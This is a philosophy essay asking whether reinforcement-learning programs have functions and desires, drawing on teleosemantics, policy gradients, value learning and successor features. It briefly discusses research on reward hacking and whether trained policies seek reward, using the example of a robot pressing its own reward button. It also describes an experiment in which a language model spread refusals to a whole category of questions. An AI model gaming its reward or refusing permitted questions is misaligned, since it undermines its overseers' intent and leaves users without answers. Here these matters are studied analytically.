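Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues for a similar view of learned behaviour. Suppose a woman learns to press the F key whenever she sees a certain picture, because this earns points she can exchange for money. The points explain why she now has the habit, so earning points is a function of pressing the key. We don't have to explain why money motivates her. The outcome need not do the learner any good, as with the addict's cocaine. Shea also gives the example of a rat that presses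 a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain. So we can't object to functions in DQN on the grounds that its reward is only a number, which does the program no good.

Not all of a program's functions come from its designers. Shea accepts that people can give a machine a function by design, but such functions depend on what the designers have in mind, so they can't explain where content comes from in the first place. Learned functions can also differ from designed ones. For example, a chess program designed to win will learn to lose if faulty scoring rewards losses. It then plays as it does because losing brought reward.

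### How reward changes a policy

Imagine a program that can pull a left or a right lever. For each lever a it stores a number h(a), its preference for that lever, and it pulls lever a with probability

π(a) = e^{h(a)} / (e^{h(left)} + e^{h(right)})

If the preferences are equal, it pulls each lever half the time. A policy-gradient rule adjusts a policy in whatever direction raises the expected reward. In its simplest form, when the program pulls lever a and receives reward r, the preferences for a and for the other lever b change as follows:

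h(a) ← h(a) + αr(1 − π(a))

h(b) ← h(b) − αrπ(b)

The number α sets the size of the steps. Suppose α is 0.2 and both preferences start at 0. If the program pulls the left lever and gets a reward of 1, the preferences become 0.1 for left and −0.1 for right, and the probability of pulling left rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.60, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing.

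Any positive reward strengthens the lever that brought it, but over many pulls a lever gains only if it pays better than average. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* derives the average change, which is proportional to

π(a)[q(a) − v]

where q(a) is the average reward for pulling a, and v is the average reward for the policy as a whole (*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this for games between two players). Suppose the left lever pays 1, the right lever pays 0.5, and the program pulls each half the time. Then v is 0.75. The preference for the right lever tends to fall, even though every pull of it brings a reward.

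Biologists use the same expression in the replicator equation, which describes how types of organism spread. A type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its current share times the difference between its fitness and the average fitness. The lever program doesn't match this equation exactly, because its expression gives the change in a preference rather than a probability. But *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) describes a simpler rule, called cross learning, that follows the replicator equation more closely as its steps get smaller. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) also shows that when rewards are noisy, a learner's probabilities drift randomly as they move towards the better action, much as the frequency of a gene drifts in a small population.

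These equations describe how shares change, whereas a function depends on why something exists now. But we can also explain why the lever program tends to pull the left lever. It does so because pulling the left lever brought more reward than pulling the right one, which is the kind of explanation the selected-effect account requires.

### Actions, weights and internal states

It is less clear what has been selected. One answer is that actions are. *Survival of the Fittest* (2024) treats the probabilities of the actions in a given situation as a population, with each action as a type. A learner with 100 situations and 4 actions then contains 100 populations of 4 types each. But an action, such as pulling a lever, is over in a moment. Reward strengthens the tendency to pull the lever, which lasts.

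In a neural network, no single number corresponds to each tendency. The policy-gradient rule changes all the weights, θ, at once:

θ ← θ + αr∇_θ log π(a|s)

After a positive reward, each weight moves slightly in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable in that situation, and a larger reward moves it further. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares the random initial weights to variation in a population, from which training amplifies the useful patterns. Since one weight affects many actions in many situations, it is hard to say what any single weight is for. Garson and Papineau address a similar problem in the brain by assigning a function to a whole pathway, or to a group of connections that learning strengthens together, as a unit. A pattern of weights could have a function in the same way.

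The desire-first account, however, needs functions for internal states that come and go, as thirst does. In a network, these states are patterns of activity, which depend on the current input as well as the weights. Training can select these patterns indirectly. In Butlin's Dretske-style example, a bird's visual system already enters a certain state when the bird sees red pellets, and learning connects that state to pecking because the pellets taste good. The state acquires the function of making the bird peck, much as the connection in the rat's brain acquired the function of making the rat eat.

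This gives an internal state a function, but the state is more like a belief than a desire. It varies with what is in front of the bird, not with what the bird needs, and Dretske called it a belief. Shea's argument doesn't show that learning gives desires a function, because he assigns learned functions to what a whole system does, not to its parts, and leaves ordinary beliefs and desires out of his account. Learning from reward could therefore give a program's behaviour a function without giving the program a desire.

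### Populations and copies

Kingsbury denies that learning of this kind is selection. On her view, selection requires something that reproduces and forms a lineage. If I consider two hypotheses and keep one, that hypothesis persists but has no offspring. Kingsbury argues that without this requirement, too many things would have functions. For example, hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but their hardness has no function.

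Garson and Papineau reply that persistence can replace reproduction if the things that persist also affect one another's chances of persisting. Connections in the brain meet this condition because they compete, so the survival of one may make another's less likely, whereas a hard rock doesn't make the rock next to it wear away faster. The lever program also meets the condition, because its probabilities must add up to 1, so when it becomes more likely to pull one lever, it becomes less likely to pull the other.

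Garson and Papineau add that selection in biology is usually cumulative, with later improvements building on earlier ones, whereas the sea only sorts the rocks. In the zebrafish visual system, for example, a nerve fibre that wins a competition for a connection can grow new branches and compete again. Garson and Papineau hesitate to make cumulative selection a requirement for having a function, because the dark wings of Manchester's peppered moths seem to function as camouflage even though they spread through one simple change.

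Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, also drops the requirement for a population. Arthur adapts an example from Richard Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Finding the right combination would take about 10²⁵ years at one random guess per second, but only about ten minutes if each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter. There is only one lock and nothing copies it, but keeping the correct letters still produces a result that chance would almost never reach.

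Arthur argues that training a neural network is cumulative selection in this sense, since the weights change a lot while performance is poor and less as it improves, so good weights last longer. One objection is that variation should be random, whereas training calculates which way to change each weight. Arthur answers that selective breeding also involves guided variation and still counts as selection. For reinforcement learners, a better answer is that they try out actions partly at random, and the reward depends on what those actions happen to bring about. The algorithm calculates which weights to credit only afterwards.

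### The leaking gas hose

Even if learning from reward resembles selection, an internal state's persisting because of an effect may not be enough to give it a function. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Christopher Boorse replied with the counterexample of a leaking gas hose. The gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to mend the leak, so the leak persists because of its effect, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

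Shea responds by listing the processes that create functions of the relevant kind: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's survival. None of these explains why the leak persists. Shea chooses these processes because they tend to produce systems that reach the same outcome in varied circumstances and have internal states that help them do so. For a function to matter to representation, he requires that the system produce the outcome in response to different inputs and under different conditions. DQN meets this requirement because it scores points from many different screens. The leak does not, because it emits gas whatever happens. The lever program also fails, because its situation never varies. Learning has given its behaviour a function, but not the kind that Shea thinks content depends on.

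A harder version of Boorse's example tests the other replies. Suppose a hose has ten leaks, and a repairman with a short roll of tape mends those that don't make him ill. The poisonous leaks outlast the others because of their effects. They also compete with the others, because tape used on one leak is not available for the next. We would still not say that the surviving leaks are for poisoning repairmen. Competition is therefore not enough for a function, and it is safer to also require either cumulative selection or Shea's varied circumstances. Garson and Papineau may then have to give up the simple function of the moth's wings, but a program that gradually learns to play a video game meets both requirements.

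### Changes that ride along

Selection often preserves useless features because they come with useful ones, as the heart's thumping comes with its pumping. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case in a small language model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained the model on 1,500 sample answers to behave about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A and gave it no questions labelled B.

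The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B, although the questions differed only in the label. The refusals had spread even though they never earned a reward.

The selected-effect account handles this case well. The model never refused a question labelled B while it was learning from reward, so refusing can't explain why reward favoured Alice. If the refusals have a function, it comes from the researchers, who built them in on purpose. Writing "I am Alice" does have a function, because it helped to bring about the reward. The researchers didn't reward the name itself, but a reply that begins with it goes on to answer questions labelled A, while one that begins "I am Bob" goes on to refuse them.

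Barzdukas and colleagues also prove two results about an idealised mixture of fixed policies. Policies that earn less than the highest reward die out, and of two equally good policies, the one that starts out more common increases its share relative to the other. Reward then explains why both survive, but not why one is more common. Side effects that occur alongside the rewarded effect during training are harder to set aside, and they raise a problem for the desire-first account, discussed later.

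### Functions without goals

Butlin sets out the parallel between selection and learning in terms of five elements. DQN can stand for learning in general:

| Element | Natural selection | Learning in DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | a population, in which traits spread or die out | the program, whose weights persist or change |
| Environment | the organisms' surroundings | the game |
| Input | the conditions facing a new generation | the picture on the screen |
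| Output | what the organisms' traits bring about | the program's moves |
| Feedback | how many offspring they have | the change in score and the next picture |

In both cases, feedback determines which features last, and so what their functions are. On this account, features of AlexNet, an image classifier, also have functions. Pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity in it, and training preserved the weights through which that pattern leads to the label "panda".

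AlexNet has no goals, however. Butlin attributes goals to whole systems, rather than to the features that have functions. A system has a goal only if its learning takes account of how its outputs affect what it faces next, and uses this to get more reward over a whole run. DQN has a goal, but the lever program does not. Although the lever program learns from reward, pulling either lever leaves it facing the same two levers.

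Having a goal in Butlin's sense is still less than having a desire. Butlin says the account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A goal in his sense explains why a system produces its outputs, but the system may have no internal state that represents the goal. Success semantics needs such a state to combine with beliefs.

### Frozen policies and behavioural copies

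Butlin counts a frozen policy as an agent because past learning still explains its outputs. If agents were instead systems that can learn to act for the sake of later reward, DQN would be an agent before it had learned anything and would stop being one when its training ended. On Butlin's view, a program gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does.

For a similar reason, internal states should keep their functions after a policy's weights are frozen. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that in a simple network that learns without a model of its environment, reward changes the weights only after the network has processed its input. The reward for a move therefore can't affect that move. Past rewards shape each choice a policy makes during training, just as they do once it is frozen. If the states of frozen policies had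 no functions, it is hard to see how the states of policies still in training could have any.

If nothing has selected a frozen policy since its training, then its training is its most recent selection, however long ago it ended. Training would therefore still count even if, as a critic might object, only recent selection does. The penguin's flippers are a different case because they went on evolving after penguins' ancestors stopped flying.

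A system's functions don't depend only on its behaviour. Suppose engineers record the move that a trained chess program makes in every position, and use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. The original learned from the results of its moves. The copy was trained only to match the recorded moves, so it would have learned the same thing whatever their results had been.

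The copy's features still have functions, since feedback shaped them, but their functions differ from the original's. If the original always loses its queen in a certain position, losing the queen there is a mistake for the original but a success for the copy, because training selected the copy for matching the original.

One might reply that reward explains the copy's moves at one remove, since the original makes those moves because they brought reward. Shea discusses a similar case, in which someone picks up a habit by watching other people and gets no feedback. Learning from feedback hasn't given that habit a function, but it may have one if it spread through a social group because of its effects. By the same reasoning, the copy's habit of castling early might be for winning. This helps only with behaviour, though. The copy's internal states may be quite unlike the original's, and no reward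 ever selected them for winning, so they can't inherit the functions that a desire-first account needs. (Models trained to predict human text raise the same question.)

### Swampman and copied weights

An exact copy could also arise by accident. Philosophers imagine Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living human being that forms by chance in a swamp. Since nothing selected his brain states, Papineau's theory implies that he has no beliefs or desires, which most philosophers find absurd. Papineau replies that a scientific discovery about desires may correct ordinary judgements, just as defining liquids by the arrangement of their molecules makes glass a liquid.

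Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, and Shea's view makes this easier to accept. Shea imagines two monkeys that form by chance. One would grasp any grape it saw, while the other would grasp 15 degrees to the right of it. He argues that when they form, nothing makes one monkey's behaviour correct and the other's a mistake. Once the first monkey has learned from eating some grapes, its reaching has a function. Swampman would likewise acquire functions soon after he began to learn.

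A frozen policy can't acquire functions from reward. If random data on a disk happened to match DQN's weights, the resulting program would play as well as DQN, but it would never gain a function from reward without further learning. This seems less absurd than the verdict on Swampman, perhaps because few people are sure that DQN itself wants anything.

Engineers often copy a trained network's weights to a new computer. Butlin's claims about agency concern particular implementations of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, similarly distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure, which exists outside space and time, from the physical objects that implement it. Neither the abstract structure nor the new computer seems to have the history of reward needed to give its states a function, because the structure can't receive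 rewards and the computer hasn't received any.

But a newborn animal's heart has its function because of the hearts it descends from, even though selection never acted on it either. The copied weights similarly descend from the original's. They have their values because the original's weights led to reward, and if training had produced different weights, the copy would have those instead. So the copied weights should inherit the original's functions, as should the internal states they produce. Kingsbury requires reproduction and a lineage, which are hard to find within a single learner but easy to find here. The random data have the same values as DQN's weights but do not descend from them, so they inherit no functions. If engineers then train the copy for a new task, reward will select among changes to the inherited weights, and the copy may acquire functions that the original never had.

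## Reward and value functions as candidates for desire

A state can have a learned function without being a desire. In success semantics, a desire must also represent an outcome to bring about and combine with beliefs to cause behaviour. Philosophers call desires directive because they represent what is to be brought about, and beliefs descriptive because they represent how things are.

Imagine a program that walks along a corridor from A to B and then to some food. Four parts of its learning might play the role of a desire:

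- The reward signal is the number 1 that the program receives when it reaches the food.
- The reward rule assigns 1 to reaching the food and 0 to every other step.
- The value function stores an estimate, for each place, of the discounted reward to come.
- The policy selects the program's steps.

### How a place acquires value

Temporal-difference learning improves value estimates without waiting for the final outcome. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Suppose you predict on Monday that there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday you put the chance at 60%. You could lower Monday's prediction immediately, because Tuesday's is lower, rather than wait until Saturday to see how good it was.

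The corridor program makes a similar correction after every step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the place the program has just left, s′ is the place it has reached, and r is the reward for the step. The prediction error, δ, is the difference between the old estimate for s and a better-informed one, which uses r and the estimate for s′. The learning rate, α, sets how much of the error the program corrects in each update.

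Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, with both estimates starting at 0. On the first run, the step from A to B brings no reward and B's estimated value is still 0, so V(A) stays at 0. The step to the food gives an error of 1, which raises V(B) to 0.5. On the second run, reaching B gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even though B still brings no reward.

| Run | Error on reaching B | V(A) afterwards | Error on reaching the food | V(B) afterwards |
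|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| In the limit | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Value spreads backwards from the food, one place at a time. Haas reports that the firing of dopamine cells in the brain closely follows this algorithm, which is one reason philosophers have looked to it for an account of human desire.

### Treating something as a reward

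On Schroeder's theory, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, by using a representation of it to drive learning. Tan explains in *Can machines have desires?* that a creature treats something as a reward if that thing tends to contribute to a learning signal, such as the prediction error. Once the program's estimates are correct, reaching the food gives an error of 1 − 1 = 0, but the food still contributes to this result, because without it the error would be −1. So the program needn't stop wanting food as soon as it has learned how to get it.

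Tan supports the theory with several experiments. One separates reward from pleasure. Heroin addicts in hospital could earn a dose of morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for as little as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for saline. Another experiment links dopamine to learning. Researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated the brain areas that release dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process that tone better, but it did not change if the researchers blocked its dopamine receptors.

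The morphine result counts against identifying reward with pleasure, and the rat result suggests that dopamine causes learning. Both are weaker evidence that desire consists in driving a learning signal. We infer that the addicts wanted the small doses from the fact that they worked to get them, which fits a theory that ties desire to motivation just as well.

If Schroeder is right, the program's desire for food can't be the reward signal. The signal arrives after the step it rewards, so it can't have caused that step, and a frozen policy may receive no signal at all. At most, the signal indicates that a desire has been satisfied. The reward rule is a better candidate, because it persists and would count food as a reward even when no food is present.

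We could count the rule as part of the program, even if it belongs to the "environment" in the reinforcement learning sense. Haas notes that this term covers whatever the learner can't change at will, which may include parts of its own body. Animals provide an analogy, since they must have something like the rule inside them. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield point out that an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to derive the reward from them.

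But the rule plays no direct part in choosing a step. Engineers can delete it after training, and the program will walk to the food exactly as before. If the rule were the desire, the program would then be walking there without wanting anything, and success semantics would have no desire from which to work out the content of the program's beliefs.

Schroeder also assumes that a creature can represent what it wants. Tan tries to explain how a program that balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart left or right could do this. The program's critic estimates the reward for each move, and its actor uses these estimates to choose. Tan relies on Shea's theory that an internal quantity represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps explain the system's success. Since the program's prediction error correlates in this way with the difference between actual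 and expected reward, Tan concludes that the program can treat things as rewards, and so can plausibly have desires.

This conclusion doesn't follow. A program could represent how its rewards compare with its expectations without representing that the pole is upright. It may have another state that represents the pole's angle, but on Shea's theory that state gets its content from its correlation with the angle, not from the satisfaction of desires. Even if Tan is right that machines can have desires, the argument explains descriptive content first, whereas success semantics requires an account of desire first.

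A similar problem affects some accounts of where human rewards come from. De Font Reaulx contrasts the view that rewards are signals from innate reinforcers, such as food, with the view that they consist in achieving goals we have acquired, such as our children's well-being. The second view covers more of what people want, but a desire-first account can't use it to explain what our desires are for, because the view assumes that we already have goals.

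### Does the program want to be at B?

On the second run, reaching B affected learning much as reaching the food did, since it produced a positive error and raised the estimate for A. This suggests that the program treats B as a reward. Schroeder would not draw that conclusion, because his theory covers only what we want for its own sake. In Haas's example of making coffee, drinking it is rewarding, while grinding the beans is valuable only because it leads to the drink.

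Haas defends a broader theory, on which a creature desires whatever it assigns either reward or expected value, even if the assignment isn't conscious. The program would then want both to eat the food and to be at B. This matches a common practice among researchers. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) notes that they often treat highly rewarding situations as final goals and situations with high value as subgoals.

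If so, the desire to be at B responds slowly to changes at the end of the corridor. Suppose someone removes the food once V(A) has reached 0.9 and V(B) has reached 1. On the next run, the program finds no food and V(B) falls to 0.5, but V(A) stays at 0.9. V(A) falls to 0.675 only on the run after that. A person who wanted to be at B only for the food would lose interest on learning that there was none. The program's attachment to B is more like the derived desire that Papineau never acquired for the corner shop.

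Value estimates can also be inaccurate, whereas desires cannot. After one run, the program's estimate for B is 0.5, which is too low because a learner that keeps walking will get a return of 1 from there. The algorithm corrects the error. In Anscombe's example, the estimate is therefore like the detective's list rather than the shopper's.

Shea's work on prediction errors supports this reading. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), he argues that these signals represent something about other representations. His test is whether a signal's correctness depends on the content of another representation. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes how this applies to a simple actor-critic learner, where the prediction error indicates that the program's estimate of expected reward is inaccurate. If that is right, the estimate must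 be a state that can be accurate or inaccurate.

One could object that the error compares the reward with the true average reward, not with the program's estimate. Tan replies that such an error could not be used to correct the estimate. Suppose there is food on half the runs, so the true value of B is 0.5, and the program's estimate is 0.2. An error that compared each reward with the true value would be 0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, so it would average zero and, on average, leave the estimate at 0.2. The actual errors are 0.8 and −0.2, which average 0.3, the difference between the true value and the estimate.

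The same example raises a difficulty for Shea. Once the estimate reaches 0.5, it is correct, but the program still gets an error of 0.5 or −0.5 on every run. If these error signals indicated that the estimate was inaccurate, they would all be false. It would be better to say that the signal represents the difference between the estimate and the latest outcome. Even if a sceptic is right that the signal represents nothing and merely pushes a number up or down, we can't explain why these changes help without mentioning that they tend to bring the number closer to the average return. So there is a good case for treating the value estimate as descriptive.

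Success semantics gives a value estimate a less precise content than the learning algorithm suggests. In the earlier two-door example, the left door had a return of 1 and the right door a return of 8.1. A robot that estimates them at 2 and 3 is wrong about both, but it still chooses the better door. Its choice succeeds as long as the right door has the higher return, so this choice gives us no reason to attribute a more exact content to the estimates. The exact number matters only when the program uses it for something else, such as calculating the value of the place before the door.

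A state can be both descriptive and directive. Ruth Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations. However, success semantics needs beliefs and desires that can vary separately, and a value estimate combines what they would contribute. V(B) could be 0.5 because there is food worth 1 on half the runs, or because there is always food worth 0.5. A change in the probability of food can therefore have the same effect on the estimate as a change in its worth.

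### What reward trains a program to do

If value estimates are beliefs about future reward, we might expect them to act together with a desire for reward, and every reinforcement learner would then want the same thing. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that trained policies generally do not aim at reward, and he defends the argument in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

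Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient learning, the kind used to train the lever program. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen whatever led the robot to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek it.

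Training that selects for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward, such as putting rubbish in the bin, so it need not produce policies that seek reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about fitness. Papineau says much the same about our desires for food and warmth. His idea of a specific function also suggests that the corridor program's behaviour is for reaching the food rather than for receiving the number, since reaching the food is the more immediate effect.

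A program can come to prefer a button to the food if it presses the button early enough. Suppose the program goes through a side door at A by chance and presses a button that gives a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for going through the door rises from 0 to 5, far above its estimate of 0.9 for walking towards B. If it chooses the action with the highest estimate, it will now go for the button. But it has learned to seek that button, not reward in general. If someone disconnected the button and put the reward behind a third door, nothing in the program would lead it to prefer that door until it had tried it.

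The argument is therefore convincing for simple learners, but it doesn't rule out that some learners could want reward. A planning program that predicts the reward from each action and chooses the action with the highest might well seek reward for its own sake. Turner now also thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, because some systems already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

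### Preferences written as rewards

Turner also denies that rewards, as people use them in practice, express how good outcomes are, which conflicts with a common way of thinking about them. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to be true.

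They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. The preferences must meet four standard conditions of rationality:

- Completeness: any two gambles are comparable, even if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to both gambles doesn't change which is better.
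- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These conditions guarantee a numerical utility, u, for every history. They don't guarantee that we can divide it into rewards that depend only on the latest observation and action. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a condition they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a fixed number γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history h with t in front of it is then

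u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. Preferences that meet all five conditions can take this form, and no others can.

Some simple preferences don't meet these conditions. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, and in each it can light either a red lamp or a green one. Its designer wants the two lamps to match but doesn't care which colour they are. The designer's preference between red and green in the second room therefore reverses depending on which lamp the robot lit in the first. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't reverse a preference, so no reward of this kind can represent what the designer wants. The problem disappears if the robot's observations in the second room include the colour of the first lamp.

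Bowling and colleagues distinguish the learner's preferences from its designer's, and their result applies to both. But the result is only about when a reward can express someone's preferences, and doesn't imply that a program trained with that reward comes to share them.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, but rewards combine into values, and the values rank policies from better to worse. Abel and Ho think the rewards represent this ranking. On their view, adding the kind of bonus that Ng and colleagues discovered is like changing a sentence from active to passive, because it changes the form but not the meaning.

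This proposal is useful for comparing reward rules, but it can't determine what a desire is for. In the corridor, a rule that rewards reaching the food ranks all policies the same way as a rule that rewards leaving B toward the food. On Abel and Ho's account, the two rules would mean the same thing there, although a desire for food is not a desire to leave B. Swapping food and water at the fork raised the same problem.

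### One outcome by different routes

The policy is the only candidate that we can always find in a frozen program, and it directly causes behaviour. But something can cause behaviour without representing anything. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what distinguishes a directive representation from a mere trigger. A nerve cell in the spine makes a muscle contract when it fires, and the heart distributes oxygen, but it would be odd to say that either one represents a command.

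Ward answers that a directive state represents an outcome only if it can bring that outcome about through different behaviours. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Attributing this intention to them explains why they would still get the ingredient if the shop were closed. The nerve cell has only one way to make the muscle contract, so we can describe what it does as simple cause and effect. A state meets Ward's condition if it *could* work through different behaviours, even if it never needs to.

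Ward also requires the state to make a specific contribution, which means roughly that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. The parts of the brain that keep us balanced help us throw a ball, but they also help with many other actions, so they don't represent throwing.

One difficulty is how to count behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these are different behaviours, even the heart might pass the test. Ward suggests counting behaviours as different only when the difference matters to what we are explaining, or only when the system that uses the state treats them differently. He admits that both suggestions need more work. The difficulty is less serious for many programs, because their designers give them a fixed list of actions.

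Some philosophers hold nearly the opposite view, that a signal is more directive the more closely it is tied to a single behaviour. Ward replies that they assume the signal represents something and ask what kind of content it has. If close ties to behaviour were enough for representation, the heart's contractions would represent a command.

In the corridor, the part of the policy that makes the program step forward at A fails Ward's test, because it can only produce that step. A whole policy is harder to judge. Suppose a robot has learned to reach the exit of a maze from any of 100 squares. Its policy as a whole brings about one outcome through many routes. But a small change to the policy, such as a different move on one square, usually makes the robot go wrong there rather than sending it to a slightly different destination. The policy therefore seems to lack the specific contribution that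 Ward requires, and it also doesn't come and go as thirst does.

The same value estimate could be directive in one program and not in another, depending on how the program uses it. Suppose a program on a grid looks at the neighbouring squares and moves to the one with the highest value. If square B has a high enough estimate, the program will step right to reach it from the left and step left to reach it from the right. If we raise the estimate for another square instead, the program will go there. In this program, there is a good case that the estimate represents B as a place to reach. DQN, however, assigns a value to each action in a situation, and a high value favours only that action. In other programs, the values only help train the policy, and engineers can remove them afterwards.

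The reward rule may pass the test if we consider the whole course of training. A rule that rewards food will train a program to turn left in one maze and right in another, and a different rule would train it to seek something else. But this flexibility belongs to the learning process, so it doesn't provide a desire that could combine with a belief on a particular occasion.

The hunger number that a designer could add to a program's situation is a better candidate for desire. Suppose the designer also adds a thirst number, and food brings reward only when hunger is high, and water only when thirst is high. After training, the program goes to the food from wherever it starts when the hunger number is high, and to the water when the thirst number is high. Unlike the reward rule, these numbers influence each step, even when the policy is frozen. They can also rise and fall while the policy as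 a whole stays the same.

Ward's test doesn't show whether the hunger number represents reaching the food, eating it or receiving the reward, since the program achieves all of these by the same variety of routes. To choose among them, we need something like Papineau's appeal to what selection favoured. The program may also have no separate belief about where the food is. If someone moves the food, the hunger number may keep sending the program to the old place until new rewards retrain it.

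## Learners that separate what they want from what they expect

Success semantics needs beliefs that are separate from desires, because we find out what a belief is about by comparing the actions it leads to when combined with different desires. A person who notices a tap while looking for food can go back to it when thirsty. We can't make this comparison for a program that can use what it learns only for the purpose it had at the time.

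### One number for two jobs

Suppose going left leads to food, worth 1, and going right leads to water, worth 0.5. A model-free learner, such as DQN, chooses by comparing its stored values for the two actions. With enough practice, it will store 1 for left and 0.5 for right. A model-based learner stores predictions of each action's outcome and reward, and uses them to calculate the values when it has to choose.

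Like other value estimates, the model-free learner's 1 combines where going left leads with how much food is worth. If the learner became thirsty, it could not work out that it should go right, because it has no state that connects going right with water.

Millikan's pushmi-pullyu states also do two jobs at once. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains them with Millikan's example of the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call is descriptive because it means that there is food in a certain place, which is the condition under which the chicks benefit from responding to it. It also directs the chicks to go there and eat, because its function is to make them do so.

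We could likewise take the stored value of 1 to describe left as the better choice and direct the learner to go left. But the hen's call is about food, so a chick that could remember it might use the information later. The learner would store the same 1 if left led to water worth 1.

Artiga objects that Millikan's account makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu, a state that both describes and directs. On theories like Millikan's, a state is a representation only if something has the function of responding to it. If a state directs whatever response it has the function of producing, then every representation does both. This may be a problem for Millikan, but success semantics can separate beliefs from pushmi-pullyus by whether their effect on action varies with what the agent wants. The belief that food is on the left can lead someone to go left, go right or send a friend left, whereas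 the stored value for left only ever favours going left.

### When food loses its worth

Psychologists use a devaluation test to find out whether an animal expects a particular outcome. They train the animal to work for some food, make the food less attractive, and see whether the animal keeps working. We can give programs the same test.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that stores its predictions apart from the worth of what it predicts. Its designers choose some features of the environment, here food and water, and a list of weights, w, gives the worth of each. The value of an action is then

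Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

where ψ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the learner can expect, discounted over time, if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. These expectations are the successor features. To get the value, we multiply each expectation by the worth of that feature and add up the results.

In the example, ψ is (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, and w is (1, 0.5). The value of left is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1 and the value of right is 0.5, so the learner goes left. If the food loses its worth, w becomes (0, 0.5), the value of left falls to 0, and the learner goes right at once.

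A model-free learner has to go left again to find out that its choice no longer pays. With a learning rate of 0.5, its stored values change as follows:

| Unrewarded trips to the food | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The two actions tie after one trip. If the learner then goes left again, it switches after the second trip. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that the two kinds of learner differ in more than speed. If the learner with successor features discovers elsewhere that the food has become worthless, it can still choose correctly on its next visit to the fork. The model-free learner generally can't, however much it learns about the food elsewhere.

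Passing the test isn't conclusive. The program with hunger and thirst numbers may also turn right as soon as its hunger falls, because rewards during training could have taught it one habit for when it is hungry and another for when it is thirsty. The test is therefore more informative if the change is new to the learner, as when a food it has always liked becomes poisonous.

Barreto and colleagues compare changes in w to an animal becoming hungry or thirsty, which suggests that w holds the learner's desires and ψ its beliefs. But they also point out that a weight can stand for how available something is, so a lower weight for food might reflect a change in belief rather than in desire. To decide which, we have to know what changes the weight. A weight that falls when the learner eats and rises when it goes without food is a better candidate for a desire than one that falls when it finds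 the bowl empty.

The equation also doesn't determine which feature is food and which is water, as with the animal at the fork. Separating ψ from w provides the theory with states that can play the roles of belief and desire, but we still need an account like Papineau's or Whyte's to explain what the desires are for.

### Expectations that depend on old wants

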